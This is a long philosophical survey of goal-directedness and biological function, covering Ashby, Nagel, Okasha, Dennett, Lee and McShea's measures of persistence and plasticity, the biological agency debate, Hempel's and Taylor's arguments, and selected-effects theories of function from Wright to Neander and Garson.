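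Ashby used the same idea to explain how animals adapt. An animal survives only if certain "essential variables" stay within limits. The concentration of glucose in human blood, for example, should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 percent. If it falls below about 0.07 percent, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver produce more glucose. For Ashby, behavior is adaptive if it keeps these variables within their limits, so adaptation is a kind of stability. He quoted McDougall's contrast between a billiard ball, which stays where someone puts it, and a guinea pig, which runs back to its hole and tries to get around any obstacle. McDougall meant to show what is special about living things, but Ashby thought McDougall could hardly have found a clearer example of stability.

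Ashby's approach has the advantage of covering pendulums, thermostats and animals with one precise idea, which an experimenter can apply by disturbing the system. It can also describe how the ball differs from the guinea pig. A card stood in the bowl creates a new resting point, where the ball stops against the card, whereas the guinea pig goes around a card in its path to reach its hole.

Ashby's account doesn't distinguish a goal from any other stable end. A dead guinea pig is stable, since its pulse stays at zero and its body stays at room temperature. Ashby avoids calling death adaptive by looking at the region in which the animal survives. But that region matters because of what it means for the animal, not because it is more stable than the others, so he needs something like Bedau's idea of a benefit to explain adaptation.

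McShea and Babcock also accept that the ball is goal-directed. In their *field theory*, a field is a large physical structure that surrounds a smaller thing and guides it. The sound from a ship guides a torpedo, the Milky Way guides a dung beetle in a straight line, and gravity guides the ball. Because the field is present wherever the smaller thing goes, it can guide that thing from many starting points and correct it after a disturbance. Plasticity and persistence are therefore signs of goal-directedness in this theory, not its definition.

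Under field theory, not everything that reaches an end is goal-directed. In *Resolving teleology's false dilemma*, Babcock and McShea (2023) say that a ball in a funnel is goal-directed to some degree, because it still reaches the bottom when bumps in the surface push it off course. A ball in a tight tube doesn't count, because it can hardly leave its course.

The degree of goal-directedness depends on how many nested levels of guidance there are and how many such systems work side by side. The ball in the bowl has only one level. The beetle has many, including systems for navigation, growth and the control of its internal chemistry. These differences in degree partly answer Nagel's worry that a concept is useless if it applies to nearly everything. Everything has a temperature, but measuring it is still useful because temperatures differ.

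McShea and Babcock think the wider class has other advantages. It encourages researchers to look for intermediate cases between simple physical systems and living things, and it challenges those who limit goals to living things to explain why goals and life began together. Tugby is also open to a wide class and suggests that the water cycle, which includes Weiss's raindrop, might well be a goal-directed system.

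But counting levels is a doubtful measure of goal-directedness. A beetle has many internal systems, but if it falls off a cliff, they do nothing to direct the fall, and it falls much as a pebble does. McShea and Babcock can say that only the relevant levels count, but they then need a way to decide which levels are relevant to which end.

Field theory also has difficulty with goals that don't exist, because it holds that guidance always comes from outside the thing being guided. No field spreads out from the philosopher's stone to guide the alchemist. Babcock and McShea suggest that wants are themselves fields in the brain that surround and guide the areas responsible for thought and movement. They admit that this is speculation and that nobody yet knows whether the brain is arranged this way.

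## Are goals in the system or in the description?

Whether a ball in a bowl counts as goal-directed depends partly on how we describe it, and Nagel suspected the same might be true of other systems. In a passage from *The Structure of Science* (1961) that Suppes quotes, Nagel called it an open question whether the line between goal-directed systems and others "invariably has an identifiable objective basis." Scientists had already redrawn the line as they learned more physics. Nagel also thought the same system might fall on either side, depending on the observer's perspective and starting assumptions. He accepted in 1977 that his own test of independent variables depends on which laws are known at the time.

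Goals aren't subjective just because we revise our judgments about them as we learn more. People once classed whales as fish, but whales were mammals all along. Differences in perspective are a bigger problem for the view that goals are in the system. If two observers can agree on every physical fact about a system, disagree about whether it has a goal, and both be right, then the goal belongs at least partly to the description.

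Nagel knew that physicists can state classical mechanics correctly in terms of ends. To find the path of a thrown ball, a physicist can start from the throw and work out the effect of gravity moment by moment. She can also fix where and when the flight starts and finishes, then look for the path that minimizes a quantity called the action. Both methods give the same path, though the second sounds as if the ball were choosing the best route to its destination. So being able to describe something by its end doesn't show that it has a goal.

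Suppes added examples from engineering. He was struck by how much mathematics engineers had developed since the middle of the twentieth century to serve goals, including control theory and linear programming, a method for finding the best plan within fixed limits. In a simple example that is not his, a workshop has 30 hours a week. A chair takes 1 hour and earns $10, and a table takes 3 hours and earns $40. The workshop should make 10 tables to earn the most money, but 30 chairs to make the most pieces of furniture. The tools and hours are the same in both cases, so the goal is in the planner's statement of what to maximize.

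Suppes also expected robots to become common, and thought they would operate on clearly teleological principles. The case of a robot differs from the workshop problem because an engineer builds the goal into the machine. Someone who took apart a car's cruise control could find the stored speed without asking the driver.

### Discovery, error or useful fiction

Okasha compares realist and projectivist views of goals. Realists hold that goals are objective features of the world, and Nagel holds that a system's organization determines whether it has one. Projectivists hold that people read goals into nature. Some of them think this is an error that science should get rid of, while others think it is useful for finding hypotheses. Okasha's verdict depends on the kind of biological claim.

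Okasha is most doubtful about the broad class of processes that Nagel and Mayr discussed. Both assumed that goal-directed processes form a natural kind, a class whose members share some important underlying nature, as samples of gold do. But the class includes growing embryos, healing wounds, migrating birds, people writing articles, and engines. We learn nothing about how a salmon finds its home stream by studying how a tadpole becomes a frog. Okasha adds that people tend from an early age to see purposes where there are none. Perhaps these processes have nothing in common except that they all remind us of someone pursuing a goal.

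This argument doesn't show that goals are only projections. A bee, a kite and a hot-air balloon stay in the air by different means and hardly form a natural kind, but we aren't projecting anything when we say all three are flying. Similarly, goal-directed processes could work in very different ways and still share an objective property. A bias toward seeing purposes is a reason to check our judgments, but it doesn't show that they are all false.

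Okasha's argument from human behavior is better. People often drop a project halfway through or change their minds, so their behavior can lack persistence, yet most theorists still count it as goal-directed. He thinks this is because people have the goal in mind. A realist should therefore look for something inside the system. Okasha's best candidate is a representation of the goal state that helps cause the process and need not be conscious. This fits the cruise control and some animals. For the tadpole to fit, its genes would have to represent an adult frog, which is much more controversial.

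Researchers who study animal minds usually call behavior "goal-directed" only if it comes from states like beliefs and desires. The ethologist David McFarland argued that not even human behavior is goal-directed in this sense, and that natural selection has left us with the delusion that it is. Okasha thinks that if mental representations cause much of what people do, they probably cause some of what other animals do, because we share ancestors and have similar nervous systems. A possible example is the piping plover, a shorebird that pretends to have a broken wing, which draws predators away from its young. It adjusts the display closely to the predator's position and movements.

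The hunting spider *Portia* shows the danger of reading too much into behavior. It makes long detours around obstacles to reach its prey, even when it has to lose sight of the prey on the way, and it seems to study the ground before it sets off. Romeo could make such a detour and the iron filings couldn't, so the spider meets James's criterion for having a mind. But experiments showed that it chooses its direction at each moment by a simple rule about horizontal lines in its field of view, rather than planning a route. Explaining the detour by a plan would be projection, and would also miss how the spider does it. The spider could still be goal-directed in Nagel's sense, which doesn't require a plan.

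Biologists also talk about goals when they explain why a behavior evolved. Worker honeybees eat eggs that other workers have laid, and a biologist might say that the workers want the hive to raise the queen's offspring instead. Okasha thinks a bee's nervous system is too simple for this to be literally true, but he defends it as a useful way of talking. Saying what the bee "wants" describes the whole animal rather than the function of a single trait. It implies that the animal's traits evolved to serve one overall goal, which is usually roughly true.

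He calls this condition *unity of purpose*, and it sometimes fails. In one species of fruit fly, some males carry an X chromosome with genes that destroy the sperm carrying a Y chromosome. The male produces far fewer sperm, which harms the fly but benefits the X chromosome. An ant infected with the parasitic lancet liver fluke climbs to the top of a blade of grass every evening and clamps itself there. This serves the parasite's goal rather than the ant's, because it makes a sheep more likely to eat the ant, which the parasite needs to complete its life cycle. So even when attributing goals to an organism is a fiction, facts about the organism determine whether the fiction is helpful.

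The philosopher Daniel Dennett took a position between realism and projection. *Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* (Bourrat and Barron, 2026) explains the three ways he distinguished of predicting what something will do. We can work from its physical details (the physical stance), from what its parts are for (the design stance), or from the beliefs and desires we attribute to it (the intentional stance). Dennett thought we should ask only whether attributing beliefs and desires to an animal helps, not whether the animal *really* has them. On this view an observer chooses the stance but can't choose whether it works. Treating the torpedo as if it wanted to hit the ship lets us predict its turns without a wiring diagram, whereas treating the ball as if it wanted to reach the bottom of the bowl adds nothing to what we know from the slope. The difficulty is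 that whether an attribution helps depends on who is predicting. An engineer with a perfect simulation of the torpedo could predict its turns without attributing a goal to it, but it would be odd if whether the torpedo had a goal depended on her having the simulation.

### Measuring persistence and plasticity

If goals are objective, it should be possible to measure something about them. Lee and McShea tried to do this for persistence and plasticity. They measured persistence by how much more often something moves toward its goal than chance would predict:

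persistence = (*G*/*N* − *R*) / (1 − *R*)

Here *N* is the system's total number of moves, *G* is the number that bring it closer to the goal, and *R* is the proportion that would do so if it moved at random. A system that moves at random scores 0, and one that always moves closer scores 1.

To measure plasticity, they plotted the length of each path against its starting distance from the goal and drew the best-fitting straight line:

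plasticity = 1 / slope of the line

If every path is perfectly direct, each extra unit of starting distance adds one unit of path length, so plasticity is 1. If each extra unit adds two units of path length, plasticity is 0.5.

Lee and McShea's first test used recordings of the bacterium *E. coli* in a narrow channel, with a chemical that attracts it at one end. *E. coli* swims straight, tumbles into a random new direction, and swims again. It can't steer toward the chemical, but its straight runs last longer when the concentration is rising. Lee and McShea checked each bacterium's position every half second. In one stretch of the channel, 13,748 of 26,303 moves (52.27 percent) went up the gradient. Chance alone would give 50 percent, so the persistence was about 0.045.

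In the second test, one person searched 40 times for a heat source hidden in different places under a metal plate, moving a finger along the lines of a grid. Of the 154 moves that started 2 to 3 grid units from the source, 101 went closer to it. Because of the grid's shape and edges, random moves would have gone closer 43.6 percent of the time, so persistence was 0.39. At distances up to 12 units, persistence was highest within about 4 units of the source, where the person could usually feel the heat. Too few moves started beyond 12 units to give reliable scores.

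| | Persistence | Plasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Bacteria | about 0.04 in most of the channel | 0.714 or 0.502, depending on the goal line |
| Person | 0.08 to 0.47 at distances up to 12 units | 0.176 |

Lee and McShea concluded that goal-directedness comes in degrees, because the scores varied with the circumstances instead of being all or nothing. They also concluded that it has at least two dimensions, because the bacteria scored low on persistence and high on plasticity while the person did the reverse.

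The numbers support the first conclusion better than the second. Lee and McShea warn against comparing the person with the bacteria, because the experiments were so different. The grid also lowered the person's plasticity. A source 3 units across and 4 units up is 5 units away in a straight line, but even a perfect searcher needs 7 steps to reach it along the grid lines. The bacterial plasticity scores include only the bacteria that reached the goal line during the recording, which may favor direct paths. Their thought experiment is more convincing. Someone who zigzags toward a goal, getting slightly closer with almost every step, has high persistence but low plasticity. Someone who mostly wanders but occasionally makes a long dash straight for the goal could have the opposite scores.

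These scores also depend on a goal that the researchers chose. To measure the bacteria's plasticity, they drew an imaginary goal line across the channel at an arbitrary point. When they moved the line further up the gradient, the score fell from 0.714 to 0.502. They say that corrections for other influences depend on the investigator's interests too. If a bacterium seeks both food and light, someone studying its search for one has to treat the other as a distraction.

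Choosing the goal doesn't make the result subjective, though. If the researchers had called the weak end of the gradient the goal, the same moves would have given a persistence of −0.045, because the bacteria favored the strong end regardless of the researchers' choice.

The measurements can't identify the goal more exactly. Both goal lines lay up the gradient, and there was nothing at either for a bacterium to find. *E. coli* also can't digest the chemical, so the scores can't show whether the bacteria were seeking the chemical itself or the food that such chemicals usually indicate. Lee and McShea accept that the scores also can't show whether something has a goal at all. A marble sliding slowly down the side of a bowl of honey would take the shortest path to the bottom and score a perfect 1 on both measures.

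### The dispute over biological agency

In recent years some biologists and philosophers have described all organisms as agents, not just as goal-directed systems. Rosslenbroich, Kümmell and Bembé (2024), in *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms*, argue that all life involves agency and that even the basic processes that keep an organism alive are a form of it.

James DiFrisco and Richard Gawne criticized this way of thinking in *Biological agency: a concept without a research program* (*Journal of Evolutionary Biology*, 2025). They argue that there is no evidence the agency perspective can advance experimental research, and that feedback mechanisms that evolved by natural selection explain the same phenomena better. DiFrisco told Quanta Magazine (*Is Life Just Different*, 2026) that agency is a psychological concept traditionally used to talk about human behavior.

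In *A response to 'Biological agency'*, posted on his website, the science writer Philip Ball accuses DiFrisco and Gawne of a category error, because they treat agency as a rival to mechanistic explanation when it is one of the things that mechanisms explain. Nobody rejects the concept of photosynthesis just because we can describe the same events as light absorption and electron transfer. Ball thinks agency is likewise real, even though it arises from molecules and natural selection. He agrees that some defenders of agency have claimed more than this, but he doesn't defend those claims.

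DiFrisco and Gawne also argued, in a passage Ball quotes, that seeking a goal is due to past selection and is "thus equivalent to adaptation." This doesn't follow, because the snowshoe hare's white winter coat is also due to past selection but doesn't seek anything. Ball makes a similar point about hunger. It evolved because it helps animals survive, but we can't infer from this how the brain produces hunger or what a hungry fox will do when it sees a hare. The fox may chase the hare, decide it isn't worth the effort, or stay with its young.

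Their objection about circularity is harder to answer. If we infer an animal's goal only from what it achieves, we can't then use the goal to explain the achievement. So goals have to be linked to something we can detect apart from the outcome. Ball accepts this and points to the circuits in the fox's brain that govern its decisions. That is a reasonable answer for foxes, and the outcome devaluation experiments give a similar one for rats. The answer is much less clear for an organism without a brain.

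The comparison with photosynthesis also makes agency seem better understood than it is. Biologists can say which reactions belong to photosynthesis and measure its inputs and outputs. Ball says only that a theory of agency *might* explain how organisms set priorities among their goals and resolve conflicts between them. He makes a good case that agency is compatible with mechanistic biology, but DiFrisco and Gawne had asked what research it makes possible, and he mostly answers with hopes for what such a theory could do.

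Bourrat and Barron avoid part of the dispute by separating the question of whether a system is a candidate for having goals from the question of whether explaining its behavior in terms of goals is useful. Such explanations are often shorter than mechanistic ones and can suggest hypotheses, but they can also leave out important details. To decide whether something is a candidate, they imagine moving it to a random place in its normal environment and ask whether it could still maintain itself and reproduce. Most organisms could, and so could many single cells and a whole honeybee hive. A gene or a kidney could not, because each works only when connected to the rest of the system in the right way.

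The result can depend on the surroundings. Retrotransposons are stretches of DNA that copy themselves to new places in the genome. Some lack the instructions for making the enzymes they need, so they can multiply only in a cell where other retrotransposons supply those enzymes. The same stretch of DNA is therefore a candidate in one cell and not in another. Bourrat and Barron admit that the choice of a "normal" environment is partly arbitrary, which is close to what Nagel said about perspective and assumptions. But once someone has specified the cell, whether the DNA can copy itself there does not depend on perspective.

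Their test doesn't identify which goal a candidate has. They note that we can describe a cheetah's goal equally well as catching prey or producing offspring, because these goals apply over different lengths of time. They set this problem aside by considering only survival and reproduction, which leaves out the goals experimenters can test most directly, such as a rat's goal of getting one kind of food pellet rather than another.

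## Do statements about purposes and functions explain anything?

Attributing a goal to an animal can help us predict what it will do, but a prediction is not always an explanation. Many mid-twentieth-century philosophers of science judged explanations by a standard that Hempel and Oppenheim set out in 1948. Under this standard, explaining an event requires deducing that it happened from general laws and earlier conditions.

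One of their examples is a mercury thermometer plunged into hot water. The mercury drops slightly before it rises, because the heat reaches the glass tube first, and the tube expands and leaves the mercury more room. Then the mercury warms and rises, because it expands much more than the glass. Given the laws of heat conduction and expansion, and the fact that a glass tube of mercury went into hot water, the mercury had to drop and then rise.

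Salmon lists four conditions that such an explanation has to meet:

1. The deduction is valid, so the premises can't be true while the conclusion is false.
2. The deduction needs at least one general law.
3. The premises have empirical content.
4. The premises are true.

A law is more than a generalization that happens to be true. Salmon imagines that all the apples in his refrigerator are yellow. That generalization doesn't explain why any one of them is yellow, and putting a red apple in there wouldn't turn it yellow.

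### Hempel's argument

McLaughlin (2009) writes in *Basic Positions in Philosophy of Science* that Hempel and Nagel both started from the way physiologists and anthropologists study a part of a body or society by its role in the whole. In "The Logic of Functional Analysis" (1959), Hempel asked whether a part's role can explain why the part is there.

His main example was the statement that the heartbeat has the function of circulating the blood. "Function" can't just mean "effect" here, because the heartbeat also produces heart sounds, and nobody calls those its function. Hempel's answer was that circulation, unlike the sounds, secures something the body needs in order to work properly, namely a supply of nutrients and the removal of waste. He then tried to turn this into an explanation of why an animal has a beating heart. In the version that Cummins (1975), in *Functional Analysis*, quotes,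 the argument is general. Applied to the heart, it goes like this:

1. This animal is working properly in normal conditions.
2. An animal of this kind works properly in those conditions only if something supplies its tissues and removes their waste.
3. If the animal had a beating heart, the heart would meet this need.
4. So the animal has a beating heart.

The last step is invalid. The first two premises imply that something is meeting the need. The third is that a heart would be enough to meet it, which leaves open that something else could. Concluding from a wet street that it rained last night is the same mistake, since a water main may have burst. Surgeons have kept patients alive with artificial pumps, and for such a patient all three premises can be true while the conclusion is false.

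Different things can do the same job, which Salmon calls the problem of functional equivalents. A jackrabbit loses heat through its large ears, but a person sweats and a dog pants. If we know only that an animal lives in a hot place and has to cool itself, we can't deduce that it has large ears. Hempel saw that we can't even conclude that large ears are likely.

We could make the argument valid by changing the third premise to "the need is met *only if* the animal has a beating heart". But the artificial pump shows that this premise is false, so neither version of the argument is sound.

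The original premises do support a weaker conclusion, that the animal has *something* that meets the need. As Cummins puts it, we can deduce "circulators from circulation" but not hearts. The weaker conclusion adds little to the claim that the need is met. To get from a circulator to the heart, we would have to add that the heart is a circulator, and Cummins points out that this addition needs as much analysis as the original statement about functions.

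Hempel concluded that functional analysis is at best a useful guide to research, but such a guide can still be very valuable. Tugby describes how biologists in the 1960s asked what the thymus, a gland in the chest, was for. Their work helped reveal how the immune system operates and contributed to research on cancer, autoimmune disease and the rejection of transplanted organs.

Salmon agreed that Hempel's logic was sound but thought that functional explanations have a legitimate place in science. Because these explanations aren't deductions of the kind Hempel required, Salmon concluded that Hempel's standard for explanation was wrong.

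### Nagel's translation

Nagel thought that functional explanations could meet the standard. In *The Structure of Science* (1961), he held that we can restate the claim that chlorophyll's function is to enable plants to perform photosynthesis, the process by which they use light to make food, as the claim that chlorophyll is necessary for photosynthesis in plants. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* quotes his view that a statement about a function is "fully conveyed by another statement that is not explicitly teleological". If he was right, scientists can talk about functions without assuming that nature contains purposes.

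The restatement also gives a valid argument:

1. Every green plant with a certain organization, in certain surroundings, performs photosynthesis.
2. If such a plant had no chlorophyll, it would not perform photosynthesis.
3. So such a plant has chlorophyll.

Nagel defended the second premise by saying that, as far as we know, green plants need chlorophyll for photosynthesis. That may be true, but the matching premise about hearts is false because an artificial pump can also circulate blood.

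One defense is to describe the system more narrowly. Nagel said he was interested in actual living systems, not in everything logically possible. Salmon explains that, at the present stage of human evolution, a beating heart is the only means of circulation available to a healthy person who isn't connected to a machine. By 1977 Nagel had written this restriction into the general form of functional statements, so that each applied only to a given period and environment, as Suppes reports in his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited and Other Essays*.

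People with artificial hearts are actual living systems too, so Nagel would have to exclude them explicitly. Cummins considered a version that applies only to animals no surgeon has altered, but found another problem. The function of his left kidney is to remove waste from his blood, but it isn't necessary for this because he also has a right kidney.

Cummins rejects the reply that only the pair of kidneys has this function. If scientists had at first known only about left kidneys, he argues, that reply would make everything they said about the organ's function false. Kidneys are a better counterexample than the artificial heart because people normally have two. Nagel doubted that his solution would work in the social sciences, where substitutes seem easy to find. If a rain dance brings a community together in hard times, another ceremony might do so just as well.

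Heart sounds raise the opposite problem, that the translation counts too many effects as functions. A beating heart is a necessary condition for heart sounds, so producing them would be one of its functions. Nagel could reply that he assigned functions only in relation to a goal of the whole system, such as survival, and that heart sounds don't help an animal survive. This reply depends on his definition of goal-directed systems, and the ball in the bowl is a problem for that definition.

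In a normal body, the valves that keep blood flowing in one direction make sounds as they close, so circulation doesn't occur without heart sounds, just as photosynthesis doesn't occur without chlorophyll. By Nagel's translation, the sounds themselves would then have the function of enabling circulation. Mentioning a goal doesn't avoid this result this time, because circulation does serve survival.

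Nagel could add that a part has to help *cause* the process it enables. That would exclude the sounds, but it would mean that the original statement about chlorophyll conveys more than a necessary condition.

### Deducing is not explaining

Cummins had a more basic objection. Even if we could deduce chlorophyll from photosynthesis, the deduction wouldn't explain why plants contain chlorophyll. He compared it to deducing a building's height from its shadow. If the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon and the shadow on level ground is 30 meters long, the building is 30 meters high. The argument is valid, uses a law about how light travels, and its premises can all be true. Yet the shadow doesn't explain the building's height. This is a problem for the deductive standard in general, as well as for Nagel.

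Cummins thinks we are right to infer the presence of chlorophyll from photosynthesis, but we can do so only because chlorophyll is part of the best explanation of photosynthesis. Nagel had treated this inference as if it explained why chlorophyll is present, when it is chlorophyll that helps explain photosynthesis.

Sometimes a thing's function seems to explain why it is there. If someone asks why a sundial has an upright piece, "because it casts a shadow that shows the time" is a good answer. Cummins thinks this answer works by giving the reason of whoever put the piece there. He then imagines a large stone that fell from a ruined building and stuck in a mosaic, where local people have used it for centuries to tell the time. The stone now has the function of showing the time, but that isn't why it is there.

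Cummins concluded that a heart's function can't explain why animals have one, because nobody put it there. He thought functions explain what a whole system can do. Larry Wright disagreed, and thought a natural trait can be there because of what it does.

### Charles Taylor's teleological laws

Hempel and Nagel were trying to explain why a part is present, while the Canadian philosopher Charles Taylor wanted to explain behavior. (He is not the Richard Taylor who criticized the 1943 cybernetics paper.) In *The Explanation of Behaviour* (1964), Charles Taylor argued that some laws of behavior could be teleological. According to such a law, an animal does something because its goal requires it.

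Taylor held that a teleological law favors one result, which will come about unless something counteracts it, whereas Newton's principle of inertia doesn't favor any direction of motion. He thought that teleological laws could be basic, meaning that no deeper laws explain why they hold. He also thought that only evidence could show whether people and animals obey them, and that the evidence available in 1964 wasn't enough to decide.

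Bennett (1983), in *Cognitive ethology*, gives a compact version of Taylor's idea. Let A be an act and G a goal, such as eating. An animal is *A/G* if it is so placed and so built that, if it soon does A, it will reach G shortly afterwards. A teleological law then has this form:

For any act A that the animal is physically able to do, whenever it is A/G, it does A.

If the goal is eating, the animal climbs when climbing would get it food and kills when killing would. We can use the law in a deduction:

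1. Whenever this leopard is A/eating, for any A that it can do, it does A.
2. It can climb, and it is now climbing/eating, because there is a carcass in the tree above it.
3. So it climbs.

This argument is valid and its premises are testable. If they are true and the first one is a law, the argument meets all four conditions that Salmon lists. It doesn't involve backward causation, because the leopard is already in a position where climbing would get it food when it starts to climb. Hempel's argument fails because its only general premises are about what the body needs and what a heart would do, whereas Taylor's law directly connects what the goal requires with what the animal does.

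But functional equivalents are a problem here too. Suppose a rat could reach food through either of two open doors. The rat is left/eating and also right/eating, so Bennett's law, as stated, implies that it goes both left and right. Taylor's condition that the act be *required* for the goal avoids this, but then the law doesn't apply, because neither door is required. A weaker law could be that the rat goes through one of the doors. We could then predict that the rat will eat but not which door it will use, as with Braithwaite's method.

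Bennett admitted leaving out many complications, but he thought one was too important to ignore. No animal does everything that would get it food. He could decide to feed an animal if and only if it lay down and stood up three times in quick succession. The animal would then be in a position where doing this would get it food, but it wouldn't do it unless it somehow knew about the arrangement. Bennett therefore changed the law so that the animal does A if it has the information that it is A/G. He called having such information "registration" and regarded belief as a special kind of it.

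The change makes the law much more realistic. It may also help with the cat at the empty mousehole, because Bennett allows for what an animal registers a situation *as being*, and the animal could be wrong. But the law now depends on something inside the animal, so we need to know how an observer can tell what it has registered.

### Can a teleological law have a mechanism underneath it?

The philosopher Anthony Kenny told the physiologist Denis Noble about Taylor's book and encouraged him to publish a critique, which appeared in the journal *Analysis* in 1967. Noble later recalled arguing that Taylor's defense of teleological explanation was wrong because of what it seemed to require about differences in state.

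One objection is that it seems we could always replace the teleological law with a list of physical states and the movements that follow them. Suppose a rat would get food by going left today and by going right tomorrow. Something else must differ between the two days, such as which door is open. If the rat has registered the change, its internal state must differ too, or the new information couldn't affect its legs. So whenever the law applies, the rat and its surroundings are also in some ordinary physical state that we could put on the list.

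Taylor replied to Noble in the same journal that year. In a 1968 paper in *Mind*, D. H. Mellor then accused Taylor of two fallacies, and L. G. Holborow replied to Mellor in 1970.

Bennett answers the general problem by arguing that a list of separate conditions can't replace one law. A teleological law is worth having if it covers a class of events that no *single* mechanistic generalization covers. If one mechanistic generalization covers them all, or perhaps even two or three, we should drop the teleological law, because mechanistic concepts are more basic and apply more widely.

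He gives the example of an animal that seems to have the goal of escaping from leopards. If it makes a certain muscular movement whenever it meets a certain chemical smell, and this rule covers every escape anyone has seen, then talk of a goal adds nothing. An observer should therefore look for cases in which the animal has other evidence of a leopard, such as a glimpse of one, or needs a different movement to get away. If it still does whatever would help it escape, the teleological law covers its behavior and the rule about smells does not. By contrast, a simpler rule about horizontal lines is enough to explain the detours of the hunting spider *Portia*.

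Bennett's answer justifies using teleological laws, but it doesn't show that any of them are basic. One such law describes a homing torpedo. Within limits, whenever the torpedo has the information that a turn would bring it to the ship, it makes that turn. This law is true and testable, and it covers many combinations of position and speed. But it holds because of how engineers built the torpedo, and they could derive it from the wiring and the laws of physics.

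A teleological law excludes a mechanistic explanation only if the law is basic as well as true. If the laws of physics and an animal's structure determined every movement it made, they would also explain why it does what its goal requires, and the teleological law would not be basic. Taylor was right that whether the law is basic is an empirical question. But an animal could pass all of Bennett's tests even if a mechanism produced its behavior, so passing them isn't evidence that the law is basic.

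### Translation, explanation and reduction

The debate showed that we have to ask separately whether we can *translate* statements about purposes into other terms, whether they *explain* anything, and whether we can *reduce* purposes to physical facts. Nagel had hoped that a successful translation would settle all three questions, but the example of the shadow shows that even a perfect translation of the statement about chlorophyll wouldn't explain why plants contain it.

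Statements about purpose may be reducible to statements about mechanism even if they can't be translated into them. "Water" doesn't mean the same as "H₂O", and people understood the word long before they knew any chemistry, yet water is H₂O. Similarly, there may be no sentence about wiring that means the same as "the torpedo is trying to hit the ship", even though the wiring and its surroundings account for everything the torpedo does.

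The usefulness of teleological explanations doesn't settle whether purposes can be reduced to physical facts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the prevailing view is that biology can't do without teleological notions because they play an important part in its explanations. Someone can accept this and still think that every purpose in nature consists of physical facts. Tugby thinks goals can't be reduced in this way, but he needs a further argument, because a teleological law about the torpedo is useful even though the torpedo's purpose consists of physical facts.

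## Is a part's function what it was selected for?

Cummins thought that a heart's function can't explain why animals have hearts. In a 1973 article, Larry Wright argued that stating a part's function already explains why the part is there. On his analysis, the function of X is Z when two things are true:

1. X is there because it does Z.
2. Z is a consequence of X's being there.

A heart pumps blood and makes a thumping sound. Both are consequences of having a heart, but only the pumping meets the first condition. Animals have hearts because hearts pump, and they would still have them if hearts made no sound.

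Wright used oxygen to show why he needed the second condition. Oxygen is in the blood because it binds to hemoglobin, the protein that carries it. But the binding causes oxygen to be there rather than resulting from its being there, so it isn't the oxygen's function.

Your heart's pumping can't be the reason it formed, because it had to form before it could pump. But a trait's effects in earlier generations can help explain why the trait exists today. The philosopher Justin Garson gives the example of zebra stripes, which, according to the leading theory, deter biting flies. Stripes kept flies off earlier zebras, which then left more offspring than zebras without stripes, and this is partly why zebras have stripes today. The explanation also avoids Hempel's problem of functional equivalents, because it describes what did happen and doesn't require that only stripes could have deterred flies.

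This kind of explanation doesn't have to show why every animal has a trait. About 1 percent of male ruffs, a kind of wading bird, look like females. Garson says their unusual features still have functions, because selection can keep a trait in a population even at a very low frequency.

Wright left natural selection out of his analysis. He wanted "because it does Z" to cover artifacts, such as the upright piece of a sundial, as well as the heart, and he denied that the phrase is short for "because things like it did Z in the past." Millikan (1989), in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, complained that Wright never explained how a truth about what hearts do now could cause them to be here now.

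### The leaking hose

Christopher Boorse published the best-known counterexamples to Wright's analysis in 1976. In one of them, a scientist has built a laser that is supplied with chlorine gas through a rubber hose. He notices a break in the hose, but he breathes in the gas and passes out before he can mend it. The break is still there because it releases gas, and the release of gas is a consequence of the break. By Wright's analysis, releasing gas is therefore the break's function, but hardly anyone would say it has one.

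In another of Boorse's examples, a hornet in a woodshed buzzes so loudly that the farmer is afraid to go in and kill it. The hornet is still there because it frightens him, but that doesn't make frightening farmers its function.

The same problem can arise with a heart. Suppose a doctor hears a murmur in a patient's heart and sends him to a surgeon, who repairs a valve just in time. The heart is still beating because it made a sound, and the sound was a consequence of the heart's being there. On Wright's analysis, the sound would then be this heart's function after all.

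In each case something stays in place because of one of its effects. But the break in the hose is not a copy of earlier breaks that lasted because they released gas, and the patient didn't inherit his heart from ancestors whose hearts made useful noises. Godfrey-Smith (1993) explains in *Functions* that later writers could exclude such cases by requiring a lineage of copies and specifying that the "because" refers to selection. These requirements made their accounts less general than Wright's formula, which had covered both hearts and sundials.

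### Naming the process

The idea that functions are selected effects is older than this debate. Garson (2020), in *Edmond Goblot’s (1858-1935) Selected Effects Theory of Function*, shows that the French philosopher Edmond Goblot proposed it at the beginning of the twentieth century. Goblot counted both natural selection and intelligent design as kinds of selection.

Ruth Millikan developed the most detailed modern version in her 1984 book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*. She calls a thing's function its "proper function". In her own rough summary, an item has F as its proper function if one of two conditions holds:

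1. It is a copy, or a copy of a copy, of earlier items that did F, partly because of the features it has copied from them, and it exists because they did F.
2. Something that itself has the function of doing F produced the item, and normally gets F done by producing items like it.

A heart meets the first condition. The second condition covers things with no ancestors of their own. For example, a cuttlefish may match an unusual patch of seabed by showing a pattern that no cuttlefish has shown before. The pattern derives its function from the mechanism in the skin that produced it, which has the function of hiding the animal.

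Karen Neander's version applies only to organisms. In *Functions as Selected Effects*, Neander (1991) holds that a trait's proper function is the effect for which natural selection selected it. Her fuller definition requires this effect to have helped the organism's ancestors, or their relatives, pass on their genes.

These definitions can give different answers. Some fruit-fly genes destroy sperm carrying a Y chromosome, and they exist today because earlier copies did so too. Destroying those sperm is therefore their function by Millikan's rough definition, but not by Neander's, because the genes harm the fly. A physician would probably prefer Neander's definition, while a geneticist studying conflict between genes might prefer Millikan's.

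Garson thinks both definitions are too narrow because they require copying. Brain cells generally don't reproduce, but some last longer than others because of what they do. He proposes that a function is an activity that caused a trait to reproduce more, or to last longer, than others in its population. The obvious objection is that hard rocks on a beach outlast soft ones, but nobody thinks that a rock's hardness has the function of resisting erosion. Garson's definition is supposed to exclude the rocks because they aren't a population, meaning a group whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. But waves throw rocks together, and the hard ones grind down the soft ones. Garson now accepts that his earlier wording of the theory created new problems.

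### How far back should we look?

The human appendix is a problem for any theory that bases a trait's function on its whole history. Sterelny and Griffiths (1999), in *Sex and Death*, describe the appendix as a relic of past selection. It housed bacteria that helped our distant ancestors digest cellulose, the tough material in plants, which we no longer need to do. If any past selection is enough to give a trait a function, housing those bacteria is still the appendix's function, and a healthy person's appendix is failing to perform it.

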